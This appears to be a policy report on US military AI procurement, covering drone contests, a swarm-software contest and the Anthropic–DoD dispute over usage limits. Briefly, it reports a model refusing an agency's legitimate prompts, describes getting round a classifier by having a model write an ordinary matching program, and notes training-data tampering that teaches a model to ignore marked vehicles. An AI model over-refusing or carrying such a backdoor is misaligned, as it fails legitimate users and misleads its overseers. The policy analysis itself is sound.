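In December 2025 the DoD began a much larger series of contests, this time with orders attached. The Drone Dominance programme covers small one-way attack drones, which a soldier steers through an onboard camera and crashes into a target. It has about $1.1 billion for four rounds, called Gauntlets. The DoD published the rules for the second round in S2MARTS's *Drone Dominance Program* (2026), where it calls the programme an advance market commitment, meaning that it announces quantities and prices first and firms then decide whether they can meet them. S2MARTS is the consortium agreement through which the Navy signs the contracts. Legally, the purchases are prototype agreements, even when one firm receives an order for thousands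 of drones.

The DoD has already lowered its ambitions. It first planned to buy about 340,000 drones over two years, with the price falling from $5,000 to $2,300 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. By June 2026 it was aiming for more than 200,000 drones and a price of about $3,000, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026).

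#### The first round

The DoD invited 25 firms to send drones to Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 2026, according to testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* describes the trials, in which about 100 military personnel had two hours of training before they tried to find and hit a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away. They then hunted for targets in an urban area. Evaluators measured accuracy, set-up time and time to find the target. The overall score also included the operators' opinion of each drone and an assessment of the firm's ability to make it in quantity.

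Nobody tested the drones at night or against anti-drone defences. The top score, 99.3 out of 100, still went to a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The British firm Skycutter entered it with Skyfall, a Ukrainian manufacturer. Skyfall has thousands of employees and makes more than a million drones a year, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, so a supplier new to the DoD need not be small or inexperienced.

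Most of the 11 firms on the final leaderboard were very young, and only one dated from before 2013. Lockheed Martin and Anduril did not compete. The price limit of $5,000 may have deterred them, since large American contractors have struggled to make such drones cheaply. The contest was good at finding new suppliers, but it could not show whether they would have beaten established ones. In a separate DoD contest for the drones' explosive payloads, Northrop Grumman was one of five winners, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026).

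#### How many drones the DoD ordered

Reports of the first round give several different totals, mainly because some count planned purchases and others count orders to named firms.

| Date | Drones | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the contest | 30,000 | Planned purchases from 12 firms at $5,000 each |
| June 2026 | 20,000 | Orders to ten firms on the DoD's public tracker |
| June 2026 | 30,000 | Drones "ordered", according to a DoD official |
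| 25 August 2026 | 22,320 | Orders to 11 firms on the tracker |
| 25 August 2026 | 13,440 | Drones delivered, including some awaiting inspection |

The increase from 20,000 to 22,320 drones probably came from an order placed with Perennial Autonomy. This company later took the place of a related firm, Napatree, which ranked third and still had no contract in June. Lower-ranked firms received smaller orders, with 2,400 drones for the second firm and 2,240 for the fourth. An order for 2,320 would be exactly halfway between those and account for the whole increase.

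The safest figure for the original orders is 22,320 drones. The 30,000 figure looks like the original plan, which officials kept describing as an order. The DoD planned for 12 winners but named only 11. *Gauntlet Phase 1* gives the largest order as up to 2,500 drones, and 11 orders of that size would total only 27,500. Some of the difference may come from extra orders that reward early delivery. In August the DoD ordered another 2,000 drones from Neros, a California startup, because it had delivered early. If the 22,320 excludes that order, the total is 24,320, still 5,680 short of 30,000.

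Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that the firms had delivered about 60 percent of those drones by 25 August. The DoD had wanted all of them within four and a half months, and more than five had passed. Only three of the 11 firms had finished: Neros, Ukrainian Defense Drones and Griffon Aerospace, a target-drone maker founded in 1995. Most of the others had delivered about half. The tracker listed nothing from Perennial, though the change of company may have delayed its records.

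Even 13,440 overstates how many drones were ready for use, because the DoD had not yet formally accepted any of those from Skycutter, ModalAI or Ukrainian Defense Drones. Roblin thinks the main cause of the delays was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from outside China, since US law bars Chinese components from these drones. The DoD knew about the shortage and hoped that large orders would encourage American and allied firms to make more parts. The first-round scores included production capacity, but a good estimate did not guarantee that a firm could get the motors it needed.

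#### Testing production before the final

For the second round, the DoD made firms prove that they could manufacture before they reached the final.

| Stage | What a firm had to do | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Show that the drone and factory met basic conditions | The firm |
| Qualifier | Fly increasingly difficult tests with its own pilots, using up at least 20 drones | The firm |
| Production test | Deliver 120 drones on schedule | The DoD, but only if the full order arrived on time |
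| Gauntlet 2 | Train military operators, who then flew the 120 drones in realistic missions | The firm, apart from the drones the DoD had bought |
| Order | Deliver at least 4,000 drones within five months, half of them in the first two and a half | The DoD, with 20 percent off for late deliveries |

The DoD fixed the price, excluding munitions, at $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,500 for a close-combat one. At those prices, a long-range entrant used up at least $90,000 worth of drones in the qualifier and could then earn $540,000 for the 120 drones. The smallest final order was worth $18 million. These stages are sensible because each firm risks a fairly small amount before it learns whether it has a realistic chance.

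The competition still does not solve a startup's cash problem. Officials wrote in an early notice, quoted by DefenseScoop, that "vendors will bear development and manufacturing risk", and the DoD pays on delivery. A firm that wins an $18 million order has to buy thousands of motors and batteries before it receives any of the money. Neros had raised more than $121 million from investors by the end of 2025, which must have made this easier. A contest with large orders and late payment therefore favours startups that already have rich backers.

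In June, 49 companies brought 79 different systems to the qualifier in Michigan. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported that 19 firms with 23 systems went on to the final in Colorado, where operators flew 1,858 sorties. The DoD planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Perennial came first for long-range attacks and Neros for close combat. According to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026), Neros also came third at long range and received orders for 14,000 drones in total.

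Officials pointed out that all 11 long-range systems reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of the drones in the first round had reached 10. The drones probably improved, but the comparison overstates the improvement because the qualifier had already removed any long-range system that could not fly 10 kilometres.

The ranking also changed a lot with the tasks. Skycutter fell from first place to fourth at long range and did not place in close combat. XTEND Reality, which had not made the first leaderboard, came third in close combat. The DoD would have lost XTEND if it had allowed only the first winners to continue. Its call for the third round gave eligible winners a separate route and kept a standard one for other firms, according to NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*.

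The rule on Chinese parts caused trouble again in August, when most of the competing startups failed to produce drones that complied, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*. Yet the DoD had planned to send about ten firms to the final for each type of mission, and 23 systems flew there. Either most of the firms replaced the parts in time or the DoD let some of them continue without complying. In the second case, a firm that had spent more to comply would have reason to object.

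#### What the drone scores left out

In the second round, the DoD scored accuracy, speed and the mental effort a drone required of its operator, along with operators' feedback, the supply chain and production capacity. For safety, a drone also had to fly stably and show whether its munition was armed in order to take part. Before the final, its explosive payload needed either approval from the armed services' joint weapon safety review or a waiver.

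These conditions mostly protect the people who handle the drone. The published criteria contain no separate score for hitting the wrong target or failing to call off an attack. Operators did have to identify enemy vehicles and command posts correctly in the long-range missions. Mistakes there may have lowered scores, but entrants could not know by how much because the DoD keeps its scoring formula secret.

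Firms had clearer reasons to add autonomy. The DoD told them that it expected drones with advanced features to do better than manually flown ones. Its examples included software that recognises targets automatically and drones that continue their mission after losing contact with the operator. Neros's winning drone can fly itself to a target that the operator has selected. Such features help soldiers when the enemy jams their radios, but nobody can call back a drone that has lost contact. If the DoD wants firms to work as hard on recognising civilian vehicles as on reaching military targets, it could put civilian vehicles on the range and announce a penalty for each one a drone attacks.

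The second-round rules also give the DoD only limited rights in the designs, so it generally cannot give the technical data to another manufacturer without the firm's permission. This makes it harder to buy a good design from whoever can produce it most cheaply, an approach that the work by Che and colleagues would sometimes recommend. The DoD has instead reduced the risk of depending on one supplier by ordering competing products from several firms.

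### The Orchestrator contest

A soldier who has to steer every drone individually cannot command a large fleet. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group announced a contest for software that would turn a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for many different unmanned vehicles. The contest offered up to $100 million, and successful firms would move on to follow-on contracts, according to DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). In the Navy's earlier swarm trials, the vehicles performed very simple or choreographed manoeuvres, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*.

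Entries closed on 25 January, only 12 days after the announcement. Such a short window suits companies that already have relevant software, staff who write proposals and contacts in the DoD. The work would be done in sprints, short periods of development with a harder task each time, and a firm that failed a sprint could not continue. No new firm could join after the start, whereas a firm that missed the first drone Gauntlet could apply for the next one.

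Some of the best-known AI companies entered the contest, though most public information about their involvement comes from anonymous sources. SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI were competing, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the DoD about limits on the use of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). A developer that resists some military uses of AI may therefore still want to work on others.

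OpenAI took part through two defence technology companies that the DoD had selected. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), people familiar with the arrangement said OpenAI's models would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, control weapons or choose targets. The Decoder reported that several defence officials also wanted to restrict generative AI to translation.

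Google submitted one of the successful entries but withdrew on 11 February. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google still signed its deal for classified networks that spring. A company can leave a contest early more easily than it can end such a deal, because nobody depends on its product yet.

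Restricting the software to translation removes some risks, but mistakes in translation can also be dangerous. If a commander tells the drones to search both banks of a river but hold fire on the north side, and the software omits the second half of the order, the drones could fire on people there. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. To test that, evaluators could give ambiguous or contradictory orders and count how often the software asks for clarification. They could also change an order halfway through a mission and time how long the last drone takes to obey. The DoD has said that it evaluated how well the software works with different vehicles and lets operators task, manage and understand them, but it has not published how much each criterion counts.

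The contest has also taken longer than planned. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* described it as a six-month competition, which would have ended in the summer. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the DoD announced progress on 19 November but named no winners, and said it would publish the results when the challenge was complete. Besides the winners' names, the most useful result to publish would be how often each system misunderstood an order.

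## Agreeing what the military may do with a company's AI

In the drone-swarm contest, OpenAI's models were only supposed to translate commands. That limit will last beyond the contest only if someone writes it into an agreement or builds it into the product. Armed forces seldom have to negotiate such limits with weapons makers, but the limits have become one of the hardest terms to settle with frontier AI developers. In 2026, a dispute over them led the DoD to exclude a leading developer.

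### Why frontier developers want a say

The maker of an anti-tank missile knows roughly what the buyer will do with it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, observes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then decide which missions the aircraft could fly. Lockheed Martin has little reason to try to restrict those missions, because it designed the aircraft for combat and the DoD tested it for that purpose.

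The same frontier model can summarise maintenance reports and propose targets. Its developer trained it mainly for civilian customers and may never have tested it for targeting. The model comes with a usage policy, which lists things that customers agree not to do with it. The developer may keep some control after the sale, because it often runs the model on its own or a partner's servers, monitors requests and releases a new version every few months.

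Defence startups such as Anduril resemble Lockheed Martin in this respect, since they build products for combat. But a startup or prime contractor that builds its product on a frontier model may also have to accept the model developer's conditions. The procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that these conditions may be in a commercial agreement between the two companies, which the DoD never signed.

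### Three kinds of limit

A *contractual ban* names a use that the military must avoid even if it is legal. Both parties interpret the ban, and if they disagree, a court or some other agreed body decides. The company has to find out about a breach before it can complain. Under a FAR contract, the remedy is normally money, paid months or years later. An other transaction agreement offers a faster remedy only if the parties negotiated one. The company may also have a right to withdraw its product, but this prevents only future misuse.

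A *reference to existing law* lets the military use the AI for anything legal, and sometimes lists the relevant laws and policies. The simplest version is the "any lawful use" clause. Government lawyers decide what the law allows when a question comes up, and courts, inspectors or Congress may correct them later. The company has no special authority over that decision. Such a clause adds little to the military's existing duties unless it also holds the military to the rules in force when the contract was signed.

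With *technical controls*, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and blocks some of them. The developer interprets the limit when it designs the control, and the software applies it before the user gets an answer. Technical controls are therefore the only one of these limits that can reliably prevent a use, but they also block legitimate work by mistake. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

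| Limit | Who interprets it | Who enforces it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual ban | Both parties, then a court or agreed body | The company, if it learns of a breach | Usually after the use |
| Reference to existing law | Government lawyers, then perhaps a court | Courts, inspectors and Congress | Usually after the use |
| Technical control | The developer, in advance | Software, or staff who monitor it | Before or during the use |

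### How Anthropic came to refuse

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave military customers a looser usage policy than it gave the public, allowing them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The policy still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The DoD did not treat these bans as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the bans were in force, after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

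In July 2025 the DoD signed a two-year prototype agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that this was one of four such deals with frontier developers that year, each with the same ceiling. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the DoD's generative AI platform for its own staff. The DoD told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the same two bans.

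On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth made this demand a general rule. In an AI strategy memo, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical controls as well as contract terms, because a model that refuses a lawful request limits the military just as a written ban does.

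Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the DoD would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or the government might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the bans. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

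Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month transition for departments such as the DoD. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this part of the order.

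The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. According to Lawfare, both let the government exclude a supplier from contracts and limit its role in other contractors' supply chains. The older law covers DoD contracts, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 can apply to all federal contracts. Rozenshtein found only one earlier order under the 2018 act, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Even after the designation, the DoD's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

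### OpenAI's agreement and the eight that followed

OpenAI announced its own deal with the DoD within hours of Hegseth's order. The company has not published the full agreement, but the parts it disclosed permit "any lawful use" and refer to existing rules on surveillance, intelligence and autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the agreement ties the DoD to those rules "as they exist today". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the company had rushed the deal.

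After protests from users and AI company employees, Altman announced amendments on 2 March. The new wording provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the AI "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI also said that DoD intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services.

Tillipman doubts that the new wording adds much. The phrase about applicable laws may leave the DoD to decide what the ban covers. The word "intentionally" could exempt information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task, unless the agreement defines domestic surveillance. OpenAI has disclosed no such definition.

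OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It says that its models run only in the cloud, that it can monitor their use and update the classifiers, and that its security-cleared staff remain involved. If that is accurate, OpenAI has more practical power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the DoD's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it was running on DoD systems. A monitor on the military version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but it could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

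This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the DoD preferred OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a supplier switching off its AI in mid-operation. The DoD may instead have preferred them because OpenAI accepted the government's authority to interpret the limits, whereas Anthropic wanted bans that applied even to lawful uses. The agreement leaves open what happens if OpenAI's software blocks something the DoD considers legal. Altman told employees that the company hoped to have models good enough for the government to accept "even if our safety stack annoys them". Such models would give OpenAI bargaining power, but it would lose that power if a rival had an equally good model and fewer controls.

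The DoD soon had more such rivals to choose from. In May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI startup Reflection to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The phrase describes the uses the DoD wanted to permit, but not the technical controls each company kept.

Replacing Claude still took months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that about 90 percent of the DoD's classified AI workload had moved to other suppliers by 10 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the DoD expected to move the rest by October. Commanders had come to rely on Claude during the war with Iran. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration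 would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. A company's right to end the agreement may therefore become less useful as the military depends more on its product.

### The government's case

The government argues that commanders and elected leaders should decide which lawful operations go ahead, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also denies wanting the uses that Anthropic banned. The local radio station WFMD reported that the DoD's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

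Even if that is true, the bans could cause problems for the DoD, because commanders who plan an operation around a tool need to know that it will work, and the two sides could disagree about what counts as "mass" or "autonomous" when there is no time to argue. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the DoD would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Nobody defending a base against incoming missiles could wait for that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the DoD that the company had no objection to that use.

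Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument about reliability in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute. Thayer says that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that the DoD cannot depend on a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

Officials also worried that Anthropic might build its limits into future models without telling anyone, which Lawfare describes as one of the government's main reasons for the designation. The worry is reasonable, because the DoD tests each new model before using it but cannot test every request that soldiers might make. But the same is true of every other developer's models, and the government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than theirs. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

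### The company's case

Amodei gave a different reason for each ban. Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an official may be allowed to read each of many scattered records, but software can combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people, which no human team could do.

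Anthropic also denied that it wanted to run military operations. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail. Amodei also said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the DoD move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

The two bans should be considered separately. Whether Claude can control a weapon safely is largely an engineering question. Trials can help answer it, and the answer may change with the next model, so the parties could treat the weapons ban like any other performance limit and review it after each set of tests. How far the government may watch its own citizens is a political question, which trials cannot settle. The objection that a private company is making public policy is therefore much stronger against the surveillance ban, even if Anthropic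 is right that the law is out of date.

Both sides accept that the DoD may buy from someone else. Rozenshtein, who wrote a week before the designation, thought the dispute should end with Anthropic keeping its terms and the DoD choosing another supplier. The lawsuits are about what else the government may do to a company that refuses.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 act go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, while challenges under the older law begin in a trial court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures later that month and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

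Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The older law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that this means covert acts, not a company openly insisting on contract terms. The DoD had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. It relied instead on a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

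The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 act, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime purchasing. On 25 September it upheld that designation 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the DoD had "ample support" for seeing continued use of Claude as a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

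The majority accepted the argument about reliability and rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The two courts differed partly because they applied different laws, but they also drew opposite conclusions about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit's decision does not bind Lin, whose rulings are appealed to a different court.

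While both rulings stand, the DoD can keep Claude out of its systems, even when another contractor supplies it. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order against contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

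If the September decision survives, refusing a contract term will become much riskier for a supplier, which could lose its place in other companies' military products as well as its own contract. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It may be able to absorb that loss because it has many civilian customers, but a startup that sells mainly to the DoD could not. The companies most dependent on military orders are therefore the least likely to insist on a limit.

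Other suppliers also bear some of the cost. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and might have to re-engineer products that contained Anthropic's technology. A startup choosing a model to build on now has to consider whether the DoD might exclude the model's developer, and would be wise to make the model easy to replace.

### One disputed use under each limit

Suppose that, after several threats against US Army bases, a base security office buys phone-location records for two million people who live nearby. It wants a language model to match the records with public social media posts and list anyone who might be dangerous. DoD lawyers conclude that this is legal because anyone can buy the records and the purpose is to protect soldiers, but the developer thinks it is mass surveillance.

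Under a contractual ban on mass surveillance like Anthropic's, the developer has the better argument, since two million people is a lot by ordinary standards. The DoD might reply that it is investigating specific threats, and the outcome would depend on how the contract defines "mass surveillance". But a developer that cannot see the prompts may never hear about the project. If an employee of the contractor reports it a month later, the developer can start a dispute or try to withdraw the model, but the office will already have its list.

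Under an agreement that refers only to existing law, however, the office can go ahead once its lawyers have approved the project. The developer can then object under the contract only if it can show that the lawyers misread the law. OpenAI's amended wording gives the developer slightly stronger grounds to object, but the DoD could still say that it intended to protect bases and that most of the information about innocent residents was incidental. The promise about intelligence agencies would not help the developer, because a base security office is not an intelligence agency. A resident might eventually persuade a court that the project was illegal, but would first have to find out about it.

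A classifier could block the request before the office has a list. The developer has to run the classifier itself, or trust the DoD to run it and leave it on. Users could also get round it, for instance by asking the model to write an ordinary program that matches two databases and running that program elsewhere. A classifier strict enough to catch that might also stop a rescue team from using phone records to find a missing pilot. If the agreement permits "any lawful use", the DoD could demand that the developer switch the block off.

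The limits work better together. The contract could define the banned use by something both sides can check, such as the number of people whose records the model processes. A classifier could then send any request above an agreed threshold to a named official, who could approve it in an emergency and inform the developer afterwards, so nobody would have to contact the company during an attack. This would answer much of the government's practical objection, but not its objection in principle to any private limit on lawful operations.

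### Whether Congress should decide instead

Tillipman thinks even well-drafted contracts are the wrong place for such decisions. A contract binds only its parties, who usually sign it without public debate and can change it whenever they like. OpenAI and the DoD rewrote a rule on surveillance within days, in response to a public backlash, and Altman announced the result on social media. Since the government interprets the law first and disputes come later, the company can seldom stop a use it considers unlawful. Tillipman argues that the rewriting of the FAR makes this more important, because every default rule that disappears leaves more for individual deals to settle.

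The administration has been willing to use contracts to regulate AI in other areas. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar lawful-use requirement for those purchases. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the DoD issued template clauses in October to ensure that the language models it buys are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A later administration could drop or reverse such terms without asking Congress.

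Anthropic's experience supports the argument for legislation. Its refusal limited what the DoD could do with Claude, but eight other companies agreed to lawful use, so the DoD could do the same things with their AI. Rozenshtein had predicted this, and concluded that only a statute would continue to bind the DoD when it changed supplier. In the example of the Army bases, Congress could require a warrant before officials use AI to analyse the movements of Americans, and the rule would apply whichever model the office used.

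A statute has weaknesses too. Government lawyers would still be the first to interpret it, often in secret, and Congress is slow. The Senate bill that Vincent describes would make large AI contractors report security incidents and worrying model behaviour, but it would not specify which uses are acceptable. Detailed rules on reliability could also go out of date with the next generation of models.

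Tillipman's case is therefore strongest on surveillance, which affects the rights of people who are not parties to the contract. The rules there should not depend on which company won the order. A limit based on a model's error rate belongs in the contract, where engineers and officials can revise it after each round of testing. The contract should also state how much notice the supplier must give before withdrawing the model. Anthropic and the DoD were still arguing about such terms when commanders already depended on Claude and neither side could easily end the arrangement.

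## Reviewing safety and legality before a weapon is fielded

A targeting tool may be too inaccurate to use lawfully even if its contract permits "any lawful use". The DoD relies on up to five checks before it fields a weapon: the developer's own tests, independent tests, a security authorisation, a senior review of some autonomous weapons, and a legal review. These checks apply under other transaction agreements as well as FAR contracts, so a startup has to produce much the same evidence as a prime. Some of that evidence is expensive, and a young company may never have had a reason to collect it.

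Suppose the startup with the vehicle-spotting software now installs it on a small attack drone.

### The developer's own tests

The startup begins by running the software on footage that it did not use for training. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a model trained on some and tested on others is barely being tested on new images. The startup should therefore set aside whole flights for testing, preferably over places that do not appear in the training data. The buyer needs error rates broken down by vehicle type, altitude, weather and camera, because a model with a good average can still fail in snow. The buyer also needs a list of known failures and a record of which software version produced the results.

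The company then has to test the complete drone in flight, which is where a startup is at its greatest disadvantage. It may have no footage of enemy vehicles, no range where it can detonate a warhead or jam radio signals, and no safety engineers outside the team that built the product. A prime contractor usually has all of these, but its decades of missile tests are weak evidence that its new vision model can recognise a civilian vehicle such as a bus.

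Developers must also keep better records. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that under a DoD instruction in force since 8 September, a person must approve every AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. Projects must record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software. A startup whose coding agents wrote most of the drone's software may struggle to reconstruct that history.

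### Independent test and evaluation

Government testers have no stake in a good result. In developmental testing, they check whether a drone meets its specification, such as a maximum error rate at a given altitude. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the drone in conditions close to combat, with camouflage, jamming, and opponents who try to fool it. A drone can meet every specification and still fail an operational test if a tired crew misreads its confidence score.

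The supplier has to provide documentation, drones in the version it intends to deliver, and logs that show what the software detected and with what confidence. It should also let the testers run the model on their own footage. A startup may have few spare drones, and its best engineers may have to spend weeks on the test range instead of finishing the product. If the contract does not pay for this support, the company has a reason to keep the trial short.

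Each US armed service has its own organisation for operational tests. In 1983 Congress created an office above them, that of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, so that someone outside the services would judge the most important weapons. The office approves the test plans of the programmes it oversees and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. It seldom oversees small prototype projects, so it may never examine a cheap drone that goes from a contest to the troops within months.

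### What test numbers can show

A run of successful flights is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that each flight fails with the same probability p, and that one flight's result does not affect another's. The chance of n flights in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can exclude a failure rate at 95 percent confidence if it would produce such a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot exclude is the solution of:

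(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n.

The 23 systems in the final of the second drone Gauntlet averaged 81 flights each. If one of them had flown 81 times without a failure, the DoD could not have ruled out a true failure rate of 3.7 percent, or one flight in 27. With a single failure, that figure would be about 60 percent higher. The last column assumes that every flight destroys a $3,500 drone, the price of a close-combat drone in that round.

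| Flights | Rate not excluded after no failures (%) | Rate not excluded after one failure (%) | Cost of drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 3.7 | 5.9 | $0.28 million |
| 300 | 1.0 | 1.6 | $1.05 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | $3.5 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 0.16 | $10.5 million |

Whether a 3.7 percent failure rate is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. An army might accept one drone in 27 crashing into a field, but it would be unlikely to accept that many attacking a bus. Testers should therefore count crashes separately from attacks on the wrong target. Even a rate of 0.1 percent would mean about ten failures if the army used 10,000 drones.

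A buyer that demanded proof of a 0.1 percent error rate from live flights would shut out most startups unless it paid for the drones. It can test the recognition software much more cheaply by replaying recorded scenes, but 3,000 frames of the same bus amount to little more than one independent trial. Replays also don't test the airframe, the radio link or the operator. The formula covers only conditions like those in the test, so 3,000 clean flights over Colorado in summer would not rule out frequent mistakes in a snowy forest.

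### Permission to run on military networks

Before the drone's software can connect to a military network, an official normally has to sign an authority to operate (ATO), accepting the remaining security risk on the DoD's behalf. The supplier provides a diagram of the system, a list of its software components, the results of scans and simulated attacks, and a plan for fixing weaknesses. For AI, the supplier should also explain where the model and its training data came from, because someone who tampered with the data could teach the model to ignore any vehicle with a particular pattern on its roof.

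Established contractors have staff who specialise in preparing the files for an authority to operate (ATO). A startup may have built its product quickly from open-source components without tracking their origins, and may have no secure computers to run it on. It can sometimes use another company's approved cloud platform, which saves time but makes the startup, and eventually the army, depend on that company. A second military office may then repeat much of the work for its own network. An ATO covers the risk of intrusion and data loss, so a program can have one and still mistake buses for armoured vehicles.

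### The senior review of autonomous weapons

Some weapons need an additional approval under DoD Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The latest published version took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service points out that, contrary to many news reports, the directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

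The rules depend on how much the weapon does on its own. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses the DoD's three levels of autonomy. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. A fully *autonomous* weapon needs no human action after activation.

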